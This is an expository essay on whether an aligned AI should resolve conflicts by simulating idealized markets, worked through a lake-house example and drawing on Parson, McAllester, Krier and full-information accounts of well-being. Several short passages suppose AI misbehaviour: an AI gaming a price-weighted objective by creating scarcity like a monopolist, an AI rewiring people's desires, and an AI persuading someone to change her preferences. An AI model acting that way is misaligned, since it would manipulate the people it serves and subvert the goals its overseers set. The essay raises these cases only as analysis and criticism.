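# Should an aligned AI resolve human conflicts by simulating idealized markets?

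## How a simulated market would settle a conflict

In a simulated market, an artificial intelligence (AI) computes the allocation that the parties to a conflict would reach by trading, then puts it into effect without the trade taking place. The idea draws on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on the goals people intend for them, and on welfare economics, the study of how well an allocation of resources serves the people who live with it. Anyone who builds an AI to serve many people has to choose an alignment target, the goal or standard the AI should act on, and that target has to cover cases in which two people want the same thing. Markets regularly handle such cases, and several writers have looked to them for a model.

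Their proposals differ a good deal. Parson (2020), in *Max*, imagines an AI with unlimited computing power that runs a whole economy. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, would have fully automated industry maximise consumption weighted by market price. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, relies on bargaining. Their shared economics is easiest to see in a smaller case, with two people and one AI that simulates the market between them.

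### The procedure

Ana and Ben share a lake house, and each wants to use it alone. They have 12 summer weeks and 12 winter weeks to divide each year but cannot agree on a calendar, so they hand the dispute to an AI, which takes six steps.

1. Record preferences. The AI works out how each person ranks every possible bundle, which here means every combination of summer and winter weeks.
2. Fix the parties' information. Ana may want January only because she has not heard that the heating is broken. The AI has to choose between the wishes people have now and the wishes they would have if they knew more.
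3. Assign starting shares. These are what each party owns, or may spend, before trade begins; economists call them endowments.
4. Find prices. The AI looks for a price for each kind of week such that the weeks Ana and Ben would choose to buy add up to the weeks available.
5. Read off the allocation. Each person gets the bundle they would have bought at those prices.
6. Carry it out. The calendar takes effect, and both of them have to live with it.

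Nobody needs to pay real money. The prices can be in tokens that the AI creates for the occasion and that are worthless afterwards.

The fourth and fifth steps together amount to computing a competitive equilibrium. Levin's lecture notes *General Equilibrium* (2006) define this by two conditions. First, each person has the best bundle they can afford at the given prices. Formally, person *i* picks the bundle *x* that maximises their utility *uᵢ(x)* subject to *p · x ≤ p · eᵢ*, where *p* is the list of prices and *eᵢ* is the person's starting share. Second, markets clear, meaning that the total amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists. A utility function only represents a person's ranking of bundles, with higher numbers for those they prefer.

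### The lake house worked through

Ana's utility is *S*^(3/4) *W*^(1/4) and Ben's is *S*^(1/4) *W*^(3/4), where *S* is the number of summer weeks a person gets and *W* is the number of winter weeks. Both like both seasons, but Ana prefers summer and Ben prefers winter. With utility functions of this form, the exponents give the share of the budget a person spends on each good, whatever the prices are. Ana therefore always spends three quarters of her tokens on summer and one quarter on winter, and Ben does the opposite.

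Each of them now gets 12 tokens. Ana spends 9 on summer weeks and 3 on winter weeks, and Ben does the reverse. Together they spend 12 tokens on the 12 summer weeks and 12 on the 12 winter weeks, so every week must cost one token. Ana therefore gets 9 summer weeks and 3 winter weeks, and Ben gets 3 summer weeks and 9 winter weeks.

If the AI had started with the wrong prices, it would have noticed. Suppose it had set summer weeks at two tokens each. Ana's 9 tokens would then buy 4.5 of them and Ben's 3 tokens would buy 1.5, leaving six summer weeks unclaimed, so the AI would have to lower the price. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras described markets as finding prices by this kind of trial and error, and economics teachers usually explain the process with an imaginary auctioneer. In Autor's *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy* (2025), a lecture for MIT undergraduates,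 the auctioneer calls out prices, sees which good is in excess and calls again until demand equals supply. In a simulated market, the AI plays the auctioneer and also works out how each participant would respond to the prices.

The obvious alternative is to split each season evenly, giving each person six summer weeks and six winter weeks. Ana's utility is then 6^(3/4) × 6^(1/4) = 6, and so is Ben's. Under the market allocation, Ana's utility is 9^(3/4) × 3^(1/4), or about 6.84, and Ben's is the same by symmetry. This means Ana finds 9 summer weeks and 3 winter weeks as good as about 6.84 weeks of each. With the same total number of weeks, the market allocation makes both of them better off than the even split by the equivalent of about 0.84 weeks in each season.

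Ana and Ben can both gain from trading because they would exchange winter for summer at different rates. With utility functions like these, Ana would give up 3*W*/*S* winter weeks per summer week for a little more summer, while Ben's rate is *W*/(3*S*). When each has six weeks of both seasons, Ana's rate is three and Ben's is one third, and almost any swap at a rate between those two helps both. Their rates converge as they trade. At the market allocation both rates equal one, the ratio of the prices, so no further swap would help both.

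### Why the result is efficient

An allocation with nothing left to swap is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The market allocation meets this standard, unlike the even split. But so does a calendar that gives Ben all 24 weeks, since any week for Ana would have to come from him. Levin notes that Pareto efficiency has essentially no bearing on justice and is compatible with one person having everything.

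According to the first welfare theorem, competitive equilibria are always Pareto efficient. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the theorem in its modern form in 1951, and the lake house can illustrate the proof. Suppose another calendar made Ana better off and left Ben no worse off. Ana's new bundle must cost more than 12 tokens, or she would have bought it already. Ben's must cost at least 12, because if an equally good bundle had cost less, he could have bought it and spent the leftover tokens on a bit more of something. The two bundles together would therefore cost more than 24 tokens. But the house has 24 weeks at one token each, so no such calendar exists. The same argument works for any number of people and goods.

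The only formal condition that argument places on preferences is that people always want more of something, so that nobody leaves tokens unspent. But the model also makes stronger assumptions, several of which Levin calls "heroic": everyone faces the same prices, nobody thinks their own purchases will move those prices, and a market exists for every good. Autor requires no transaction costs, no market power, full information and no externalities, which are effects on people that no price covers.

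In ordinary life, two people dividing a lake house would break most of these conditions. Ana knows that she is half the market, so she would haggle. A simulation has an advantage here because the AI can stipulate that the simulated Ana takes prices as given, that trading costs nothing and that every week is for sale. But it can't satisfy every condition by stipulation. If Ben's winter guests ruin the boat that Ana uses in July, her summer weeks are worth less, and a price for weeks alone will not account for the damage. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) highlights assumptions that economists seldom state, including a fixed list of whose welfare counts and preferences that come from outside the model. A neighbour across the lake who loses sleep over Ben's parties is not on the list, so the calendar can be efficient for Ana and Ben but bad for the neighbour. The assumption about preferences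 would fail if a persuasive AI talked Ana into loving winter. That would change which calendars count as efficient, and the theorem gives no grounds for objecting.

The second welfare theorem shows that, under stronger assumptions, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some prices and some starting shares, so a market can reach the efficient allocations that people find fair. The lake house example shows why. At an efficient allocation that leaves both people with some of each season, Ana and Ben must be willing to swap winter weeks for summer weeks at the same rate, or they could still make a trade that benefits both. That rate can serve as the price ratio. If Ana starts with 9 summer and 3 winter weeks, Ben starts with the rest, and all weeks have the same price, neither will want to trade.

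The stronger assumptions ensure that people want to keep their bundles at this price. Levin's version requires that everyone starts with a little of everything, that preferences don't jump suddenly between nearly identical bundles, and that preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture at least as well as the extremes. If Ana wanted either a whole summer or a whole winter, she might prefer her mixed bundle to any small swap but still want to exchange all of it for one season. There might then be no price that supports the calendar. The first theorem does not need convexity.

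Economists often take the second theorem to justify treating efficiency and fairness separately. On this view, one can set the starting shares by any standard of justice and let the market do the rest. Autor says the two aims are free of conflict only if lump-sum transfers are feasible. A lump-sum transfer is one whose size does not depend on anything the person does, so it gives nobody a reason to behave differently. Governments rarely manage this, since taxing income discourages people from earning it. An AI that assigns tokens inside a calculation can do it more easily, as long as the tokens do not depend on facts that people can alter or hide. In a second paper under the title *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) adds that the separation also assumes stable preferences. If what someone wants shifts with the context in which an institution asks, there may be no single set of prices that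 supports the chosen allocation in all of those contexts.

### Bargaining without prices

People can also reach efficient outcomes without an auctioneer, by making deals. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another three tons of crops, worth $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, and he gives up that $3 if he keeps it. The law changes who pays whom, but the herd ends up the same size because the third steer costs the cattle-raiser the same amount either way.

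The general statement, now called the Coase theorem, is that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase never presented it as a theorem. A law-and-economics encyclopedia entry on FindLaw identifies one passage as the closest he came, and in it he insists that somebody must first settle who has which right, because otherwise there is nothing to trade. Proposals for a delegate market, in which AI agents actually trade or bargain on people's behalf and bind them to the deals, rely on this result more than on the welfare theorems. Cheap, tireless negotiators would reduce the cost of bargaining, which is the main difference between ordinary disputes and Coase's ideal case.

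Coase also claimed that resources end up being used the same way under either law, but this claim applies less well to Ana and Ben. It holds for the farmer and the cattle-raiser because both run businesses, and the most profitable herd size does not depend on which of them is richer. Ana and Ben want weeks for their own enjoyment. If Ben owned most of the house, he would use it more in both seasons, and the final calendar would be efficient but different. Even for the two businesses, the theorem gives only a range for the payment. Coase says the amount depends on how shrewdly the parties bargain, and that it affects their income and wealth but not the allocation of resources. People in a dispute, however, may be arguing mostly about that amount.

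### The appeal as an alignment target

An AI that settles conflicts by its own view of what is best would have to decide whether Ana's swimming is worth more than Ben's skiing. To settle conflicts over religion, family life or land use this way, it would need a ranking of ways of life that no large society has ever agreed on. A simulated market doesn't need such a ranking. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the great merit of real markets. In a 1976 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that the market order reconciles people's competing purposes to the benefit of all, "without, however, assuring that the more important comes before the less important". He didn't consider this a defect, because such an order has no single scale of importance. People who believe that some purposes really are more important than others will see it as a defect.

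The other attraction is that the outcome depends on how much people want things. The market calendar reflects what Ana and Ben care about, whereas the even split would be the same for any two people, even if both loved summer or one could not stand the cold. McAllester compares purchases to votes on what to produce, and regards an economy's response to those votes as a form of alignment with human value. Unlike a ballot in which each side wins or loses, a budget lets people spend more on what matters more to them.

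"How much" has a narrow meaning here, however. The calculation measures the strength of Ana's feelings only by what she would give up in winter weeks to get summer weeks. Doubling all her utility numbers would not change the calendar. One benefit is that she gains nothing by protesting louder than Ben, but she would also still get 9 and 3 if the lake house were the one happy place in her life and a mild convenience in Ben's. The most someone would give up for a thing, which economists call their willingness to pay, also rises with wealth as well as desire. McAllester concedes that the rich have more votes in this system, although the needs of the poor are more pressing, and suggests that market prices would reflect human value better if all consumers had the same basic income.

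The lake-house example avoided that worry by giving both people 12 tokens. But the welfare theorems don't require equal budgets. Equal budgets reflect a view about what Ana and Ben owe each other, and the 9 and 3 depend on that view as much as on anyone's taste for summer. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, make a similar point about algorithms that add up benefits across people: giving everyone the same weight in the total is already a position on how benefits should be distributed, even though it looks neutral. Qizilbash (2019), in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*, argues that welfare economics is not value-free and finds several values in its standard framework, efficiency and equity above all. If that is right, an AI cannot avoid moral choices by handing them to a simulated market, because somebody has to make them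 when setting the market up. The choice is easy to see in the case of equal budgets, but one also has to ask what value judgement each of the other five steps contains.

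## Proposed designs: central computation, bargaining agents and equal-budget auctions

The leading proposals would all treat Ana and Ben somewhat differently from the six steps. In some, a central computer calculates prices for a whole economy but leaves people free to buy what they like. In others, Ana and Ben each get an AI agent, and the two agents reach a deal.

These two families differ in what makes the result binding. A simulated market binds Ana and Ben because one system predicted the result, whereas a delegate market binds them because their agents both accepted the deal when either could have refused it. Both arrangements can misjudge Ana, but in a delegate market she has an agent that works for her alone, and she can correct or replace it before the next deal.

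### Computing prices centrally

The idea of computing a market goes back to a dispute about socialism. In the 1920s the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not allocate resources efficiently, because only market prices provided the information they needed. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, taking the place of Walras's auctioneer. Hayek objected that no office could gather and process the necessary data in time.

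Lange's final reply came out in 1967, after his death. He wrote that he would now simply put the equations on a computer, and that the market could be seen as an old computing device for solving them. He thought the computer had a social advantage besides speed, because a real market reaches equilibrium by trial and error, and each change in price makes some people richer and others poorer. A computer can try out wrong prices without anybody trading at them.

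Lange's scheme would have replaced only some markets. As Parson points out, it left jobs and consumer goods to real markets. The board would set prices mainly for what factories buy from one another.

Parson's thought experiment starts from Lange's and removes the limits on computing power. He calls the AI "Max" and considers three versions of it. The first, Quantity Max, sets what every firm will receive and must produce. Its calculations are always correct, but Parson rejects it because human managers would still have some discretion and private information. They could use both to cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers, and more computing power would not remove their incentive to do so.

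Price Max sets the price of everything and lets firms decide how to respond. Managers can now earn more by running their firms well, so their interests fit better with the plan. But the AI has to work out for itself what buyers want and what every producer can do, and the state has to suppress black markets where people trade at other prices. If the AI does all this perfectly, much of its work only reproduces prices a market would have generated.

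That leads Parson to the version he finds most promising, Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do today, and the AI then adds a tax or subsidy to account for the sale's effects on everyone else. At the lake house, Ana and Ben would trade weeks with each other. The AI would simulate only the missing market, the one for damage, and add a charge to Ben's winter weeks for the damage his guests do to the boat.

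In all three versions, people choose what they consume. Parson gives moral reasons for this, and he also dislikes being told what to consume. His practical reason is that the AI may only be able to learn what people want by watching what they freely choose, and it would lose that evidence if it assigned consumption.

Max could still have a great deal of power over individuals. Suppose Ana would pay up to five tokens for a week that Ben would sell for as little as three. Both would accept any price in between, so an AI that knows both limits can divide the gain between them in any proportion. Parson suggests that it could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, reducing inequality a little with every transaction. It could also take part of the gain as tax without discouraging any trade. But whoever controls the AI could use the same ability to penalise people for their religion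 or private habits.

Parson therefore wants a democratic process to set the AI's goal through a few numbers that voters can understand: how much to favour the worse off, how heavily to discount the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh consumption against things like the environment. He thinks the biggest risk attached to the goal is that someone captures this process, since anyone who could change the goal slightly would gain enormous power. Although his design is centralised, he imagines each person having a representative, a personal AI called "Mini-Max" that learns what is good for its user and passes on only what the central system needs.

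### McAllester's shadow prices

McAllester asks whether a fully automated economy would need central planning or competing agents, and uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to argue in four steps that the two are closely related.

The first describes production. There is a list of commodities, numbered *i*, and a list of production processes, numbered *k*. Each process runs at some rate *zₖ*. At a rate of one, it uses up an amount *Inₖᵢ* of commodity *i* and makes an amount *Outₖᵢ*. Nature supplies a further amount *Endowᵢ*. What remains for consumers is

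*xᵢ = Endowᵢ + Σₖ zₖ(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)*,

and a plan is feasible only if no *xᵢ* is negative.

In the second step, consumers buy the goods on offer, and *pᵢ* is the price at which they buy exactly the amount available. McAllester sets *pᵢ* to zero for commodities that never reach consumers because production uses up the whole supply.

Third, he sets the goal of maximising consumption weighted by price, *Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ*. He counts a plan as good if no small, feasible change in the rates would increase this total at current prices.

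Suppose nature supplies 100 logs a day. A sawmill cuts each log into two planks, a workshop makes a table from four planks, and a boatyard makes a boat from ten. Consumers buy only tables and boats. At the current output, tables sell for $40 and boats for $120. Two boats take as many planks as five tables but bring in $240 instead of $200, so the plan fails the test and the AI should build more boats. As boats become more common, their price falls, while tables become scarcer and more expensive. Once boats sell for $110 and tables for $44, twenty planks bring in $220 either way, and no small shift between the two would bring in more.

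The fourth step puts a price on the commodities that consumers never buy. One more plank is now worth $11 to the economy, since it provides a quarter of a $44 table or a tenth of a $110 boat. This is the plank's shadow price, which McAllester writes as *λᵢ*. A log yields two planks, so its shadow price is $22. With these prices, each process's profit can be calculated separately. The workshop spends $44 on planks for each table and sells it for $44, so it breaks even, as do the boatyard and the sawmill. An older table design that needs five planks would lose $11 per table, so nobody uses it.

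By Kantorovich's theorem, a plan passes the test if and only if there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. In symbols, *Σᵢ(pᵢ + λᵢ)(Outₖᵢ − Inₖᵢ)* is zero for every running process and at most zero for every idle one. A central computer could therefore assign each process to a separate agent, give the agents the prices and ask them to look for profit. When no agent can find any, the plan passes the test.

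McAllester's design simulates a market only among the factories. Consumers still make real purchases, and the AI calculates everything else from the resulting prices.

The test can also pass a plan that could be improved, as McAllester acknowledges. Suppose people would pay $15 for a plank to use as a shelf. The AI should sell them some, because a plank in a table or boat is worth only $11. But the test values planks for consumers at zero until somebody offers them for sale, so a plan that sells none still passes. A second difficulty is that prices change with output, while the test evaluates each change at fixed prices. An AI that pursued the total value of sales and accounted for its own influence on prices could sometimes raise that total by making boats scarce, as a monopolist does. McAllester warns in general terms that automated pursuit of this objective might have alignment vulnerabilities,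 and this looks like one.

McAllester does not say who owns the logs, but ownership would affect the plan. If every process breaks even, the processes keep none of the $2,200 a day that consumers pay for tables and boats. That amount is exactly the shadow value of the 100 logs, and in a market version of this economy it would go to the logs' owners. Their spending would then help to set the prices of tables and boats.

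### Agents that bargain for people

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, rejects the idea of a single all-knowing planner as "the central planner's fallacy". He thinks people reveal much of what a planner would need to know only by making their own choices. He also expects economic pressure against using a single system, since running the most general model for every specialised task would be very expensive. He instead proposes a large population of agents, including a personal advocate for each individual that learns what its user wants and bargains for it.

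One of his examples is a delivery truck whose best route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel trucks entering the street, and the truck's agent compares this fee with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs the same street to reach the hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the way. Unlike a ban on traffic, this arrangement can treat the two trips differently according to how much each one matters.

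As in Coase's cattle example, the law determines who pays whom. If truck operators had the right to use the street, the family would have to pay them to stay away. Krier recognises this and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights that courts and legislatures have established and leave changes to democratic politics.

In his second example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. The developer's agent has to find a price at which every homeowner would agree. If the building is worth more to the developer than the neighbourhood's character is to the residents, the developer pays them and builds. Otherwise the project does not go ahead. Because each homeowner has a veto, any of them could hold out for an absurd sum, and Krier proposes a bargaining club to discourage this. He would also make a group that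 blocks a project compensate the people who lose out as a result, such as tenants who would face higher rents. This would substantially change who owns what, because homeowners would keep the veto but outsiders would gain a claim to the benefits of a building that does not yet exist.

Krier distinguishes economic negotiations, in which willingness to pay determines the outcome, from democratic ones, in which everyone has an equal vote. He suggests the first for commercial matters such as delivery routes and the second for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But his example of the ugly building concerns the character of a neighbourhood, and he settles it with payments. The choice of method could easily decide the case, because a rich developer might buy the residents' agreement and still lose a vote among them. Krier says that agents can switch between the two modes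 depending on the issue, but this leaves open who decides what kind of issue it is.

His proposal also shows how a delegate market can come to resemble a simulated one. He expects agents to manage a million tiny transactions in the background, so the family with the asthmatic child would not approve each truck, or even hear about it. Their agent would predict what they would accept and commit them to it, much as a central AI would. They have agreed only to let the agent act for them, and their protection depends on whether they can see what it does and change its instructions.

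In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) study the economics of such agents more generally. They expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and make contracts. They also point out that agents make it easier to find out what people prefer, enforce contracts and verify identities, which would allow market designs that are impractical today. For example, Ana would never rank 200 possible calendars, but her agent might do it in a moment. Shahidi and colleagues also warn of prices that become harder to understand and of congestion, since everyone's agent may receive thousands of offers if sending one is free. They consider it an empirical question whether people would be better off overall.

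Their work assumes that people will keep using markets for some of what they want. In workshop slides on the same subject, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) give an example of a transaction cost that isn't a waste. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut wrote that he enjoyed going out to buy an envelope because of the people he met on the way. Similarly, if Ana and Ben enjoy arguing over the calendar every spring, an agent that spares them the argument takes away that pleasure.

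The British government is also funding delegate markets through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Scaling Trust programme has a budget of nearly £50 million. Obadia (2026), the thesis that sets out the programme's aims, describes agents as faithful representatives that negotiate for people and verify that others keep their side of a deal. ARIA explicitly contrasts this picture with an all-powerful, all-knowing AI. The programme includes an arena where, according to ARIA, agents will run autonomous organisations in a small real economy, trading, making payments and selling products. The arena could show whether agents can make secure deals with one another, but it would not settle which rights people should have when the bargaining begins.

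### Auctions with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "sandbox economies", digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another and which can be more or less separate from the ordinary economy. In one proposed design, every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and agents use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. This design is based on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with equal purchasing power and the result is fair if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Agents would need their users' explicit permission to bid, and large bids might require further approval.

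This is an equal-budget market, like the one that gave Ana 9 summer weeks and 3 winter weeks, but here the currency can keep its value from one dispute to the next. Tomašev and colleagues describe two agents seeking the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way, receives compensation in the virtual currency, and spends it later on something its user cares about more.

A lasting currency changes the lake-house result. Suppose Ana and Ben also share a car, and each of them gets 24 tokens a year to cover both. The house matters more to Ana, so she spends 18 tokens on it and 6 on the car, while Ben does the reverse. Each divides their house tokens between the seasons in the same proportions as before, so Ana spends 13.5 on summer and 4.5 on winter, and Ben spends 1.5 on summer and 4.5 on winter. With 12 weeks in each season, a summer week costs 1.25 tokens and a winter week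 costs 0.75. Ana gets 10.8 summer weeks and 6 winter weeks, and Ben gets 1.2 and 6. In return, Ben gets the car three quarters of the time.

The calendar now reflects how much more the house matters to Ana than to Ben, at least insofar as she will give up time with the car for it. But if Ana cares intensely about both the house and the car and Ben barely cares about either, equal budgets still treat them the same.

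Equal currency does not guarantee equal bargaining power either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A better agent might also bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. The auction takes only participants into account, so the design needs another way to protect people who have no agent or do not want one.

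### Trade between moral outlooks

Some writers hope that trade can also help when people disagree about what is right. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that most of humanity will come to agree on the correct moral view, so they ask how much good could come from bargains among people with different values.

Suppose two groups each own some forests and some farms. One cares most about wilderness and the other about ending factory farming. The first could close its farms in exchange for the second's promise to leave its forests standing, and both would think the world had improved. Advanced AI could make such trades easier to find and the promises easier to enforce. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach conditions to this hope, including that power is not too concentrated and that people cannot profit from threats.

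In this setting, the starting shares are the resources and power that each moral outlook's supporters hold. If a view's supporters are few or poor, they have little to trade, however good their arguments are. Trade can produce a compromise that the parties prefer to conflict, but it does not test whether any of them is right.

### Imposing the computed result

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl come closest to describing a world without any of these choices. Their book *Radical Markets* (2018) mostly proposes new kinds of real market, but in the epilogue they look further ahead. According to *Why Markets?*, a review of the book by Dagan (2019), they regard a market as a giant computer made up of human minds. Once digital computers have more capacity than all human minds combined, perhaps in the 2050s, machines might learn the patterns in people's behaviour and distribute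 goods and jobs as well as people could by choosing for themselves. Computers would then tell people what to produce and give them what they should consume.

Posner and Weyl do not recommend this. They acknowledge "obvious dystopic risks", especially if the system governed careers, politics or romance, and leave it to science fiction writers to consider whether people would live more meaningful lives under it. Dagan thinks the scenario nevertheless follows from their reason for valuing markets. If markets are good only because they satisfy people's preferences, then choices matter only as a way to discover and satisfy those preferences, and a machine that could do this better would make the choices unnecessary. Dagan accepts this reasoning but rejects the premise, because he believes people are entitled to run their own lives even when someone else could satisfy their preferences more efficiently.

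The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* is more sympathetic to replacing markets. It suggests that computers may soon allocate resources better than markets do, and it favors "postmarket" arrangements that give people more autonomy. But it does not argue for imposing whatever a market would have produced. It also describes computation as an easier problem than getting people to supply the necessary information without either market transactions or extreme surveillance.

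None of these writers defends a pure simulated market, in which an AI computes what trade would have produced and imposes the result on the parties. Lange, Parson and McAllester keep real consumer choice, while the other designs rely on agents or parties that can turn down a deal. In the comparison below, only the lake-house procedure and the future that Posner and Weyl describe leave people no way to refuse.

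| Design | Who computes | Who owns what at the start | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake-house procedure | One AI | Equal tokens | No |
| Lange's planning | A planning board with a computer | The public owns industry | Consumers and workers can; factories must use the board's prices |
| Pigovian Max (Parson) | Buyers and sellers set prices; an AI adds taxes and subsidies | Mostly left open | They can decline a trade but not its tax |
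| Automated production (McAllester) | An AI plans production, using prices from real purchases | Left open | Consumers can decline to buy |
| Personal advocates (Krier) | Each person's agent | Rights under existing law, which voters can change | Agents can reject deals; votes bind the minority |
| Equal-budget auction (Tomašev and colleagues) | Agents bid against one another | Equal virtual currency | Users can withhold permission to bid |
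| Moral trade (Moorhouse and MacAskill) | The parties, perhaps with AI help | Whatever resources and power each party has | Yes, though threats can undermine this |
| Posner and Weyl's future scenario | Computers that predict preferences | Computers assign goods and jobs | No |

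## Full information: how it changes what people want and what they trade

In the second step at the lake house, the AI has to decide what Ana and Ben know. Giving them all the facts would keep Ana from spending tokens on January weeks in a house with broken heating, and it is close to what textbook models of markets assume. But extra information can also change what Ana wants, and then the AI has to decide which version of her to trade on behalf of. It can also prevent trades that both people would gladly have made while they were uncertain.

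### Trading for a better-informed Ana

The broken heating is an easy case. Ana wants a warm house beside a frozen lake, and she learns only that she won't have one in January. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) repeats a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone wants to drink what he thinks is a glass of gin but is really petrol. Telling him the truth changes what he will choose to drink, but not his underlying aim.

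Suppose Ana has never skated. The AI predicts that after a few winters of skating she would care about the two seasons equally, so her utility would be *S*^(1/2) *W*^(1/2) instead of *S*^(3/4) *W*^(1/4). If the AI trades for this better-informed Ana, she spends 6 of her 12 tokens on each season, while Ben still spends 3 on summer and 9 on winter. Together they spend 9 tokens on the 12 summer weeks and 15 on the 12 winter weeks, so a summer week costs 0.75 tokens and a winter week costs 1.25. Ana gets 8 summer weeks and 4.8 winter weeks, and Ben gets 4 and 7.2.

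Ben's utility falls from about 6.84 to about 6.22 because Ana's simulated demand has raised the price of winter weeks. Ben is therefore also affected by how well the AI informs the simulated Ana about her own tastes. If the real Ana never takes up skating, he has given up winter weeks for a preference she doesn't have.

Still, many philosophers think the informed wishes are the ones that matter. According to a full information account of well-being, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, including what living through each option would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two lives was the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Later supporters include the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls.

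In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for this, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and the desires that remain count as rational. Peter Railton changed the account in 1986 because a fully informed person may not want something the real person needs. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a chart of the rocks in the lake, since she would already know where they are, but the real Ana needs one. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. Something is good for Ana if a fully informed Ana, free of errors in reasoning and thinking about the real Ana's situation, would want the real Ana to want it.

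Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, were early to recommend accounts like these as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI. They feared that an AI told to satisfy people's desires might find it easier to rewire everyone to enjoy lying on the ground than to build the world people want now. Using informed preferences avoids the crudest forms of this rewiring, but information changes desires too, so the AI would still need some way to distinguish teaching Ana about winter from talking her into it.

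### Whether one adviser could judge every life

Railton's adviser has to know what every option would be like to experience, and between 1988 and 1995 several philosophers argued that nobody could. David Velleman pointed out that there are many ways to present the same fact vividly. A film of a frozen lake, a table of temperatures and a friend's story about falling through the ice might all be accurate but leave Ana with different desires. Requiring full information does not settle which presentation to use, so the AI would have to pick one.

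Sobel asked in 1994 how an adviser could gain the necessary experience. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the argument and the replies to it, describes two ways. In the serial version, the adviser lives through one possible life after another and remembers them all, but those memories alter later experiences. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has experienced one possible first kiss can't experience the others as someone who has never kissed anybody. In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next. This keeps earlier lives from affecting later experiences, but the adviser may reach different verdicts at different times, and somebody has to combine them.

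Connie Rosati doubted that a suitable adviser would have enough character of its own to give advice. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her point with ice cream flavours. A person who picks liquorice over peach has the same tastes afterwards. But a person who chooses between a life of caring how other people feel and a life of stubbornly ignoring it also chooses which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

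Rosati also argued that the real person might not care what the adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser must feel the friends' discomfort to be fully informed, and may therefore want her to keep quiet. But if the woman has no empathy, following this advice gives her nothing she cares about.

If a person can't appreciate every option from a single standpoint, the order in which they learn things may determine what they end up preferring. Suppose the simulated Ana learns to sail before she learns to skate, and comes to see winter mainly as a time to repair the boat. She spends seven eighths of her tokens on summer and gets about 9.3 summer weeks and 1.7 winter weeks, rather than the 8 and 4.8 she gets if she learns to skate first. She ends both histories with the same facts and skills, and makes no mistake in either. Ben's winter still varies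 by about three weeks depending on which history the AI happens to run.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that one could define full information more modestly, as everything a person is capable of knowing, and that Rosati might accept such an account. But Don Loeb, another critic whom Gwern discusses, objected that if only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for them depends implausibly on when they live.

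Other defenders require less accuracy of the adviser. Gwern notes that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who must never err, and thinks this standard would rule out every moral system, because one could construct cases in which any of them might go wrong. Anton Tupa's doctoral thesis argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without living it. A reader commenting on Gwern's summary suggests that when a person's informed selves disagree about two lives, the lives may simply be incomparable. Another commenter says that anyone can rank some pairs, such as a day with a good book and a day of being beaten up by angry baboons.

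These replies work well in the lake house case, where the AI only has to predict how Ana would feel about a few more weeks on the ice, and she would be recognisably the same person afterwards. They work less well for the system Posner and Weyl imagined, in which computers would assign people their jobs. A career can shape the tastes by which someone later judges it, so a person might end up glad to have had whichever of several careers they were assigned.

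### Why idealise at all

Even if a perfect adviser were possible, it is not obvious why its wishes should replace Ana's. David Enoch raised this problem in 2005 for subjectivists, who hold that things are good for people because people desire them. He compared the adviser to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no such reason to charge it. Similarly, it makes sense to improve Ana's desires if they track an independent truth about what is good for her, but subjectivists deny that there is such a truth.

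Enoch thinks this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that petrol is good for the man who wants to drink it. If they switch to informed desires only because the results look better, they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already had. He exempts those who openly propose replacing a confused everyday idea of value with informed desire.

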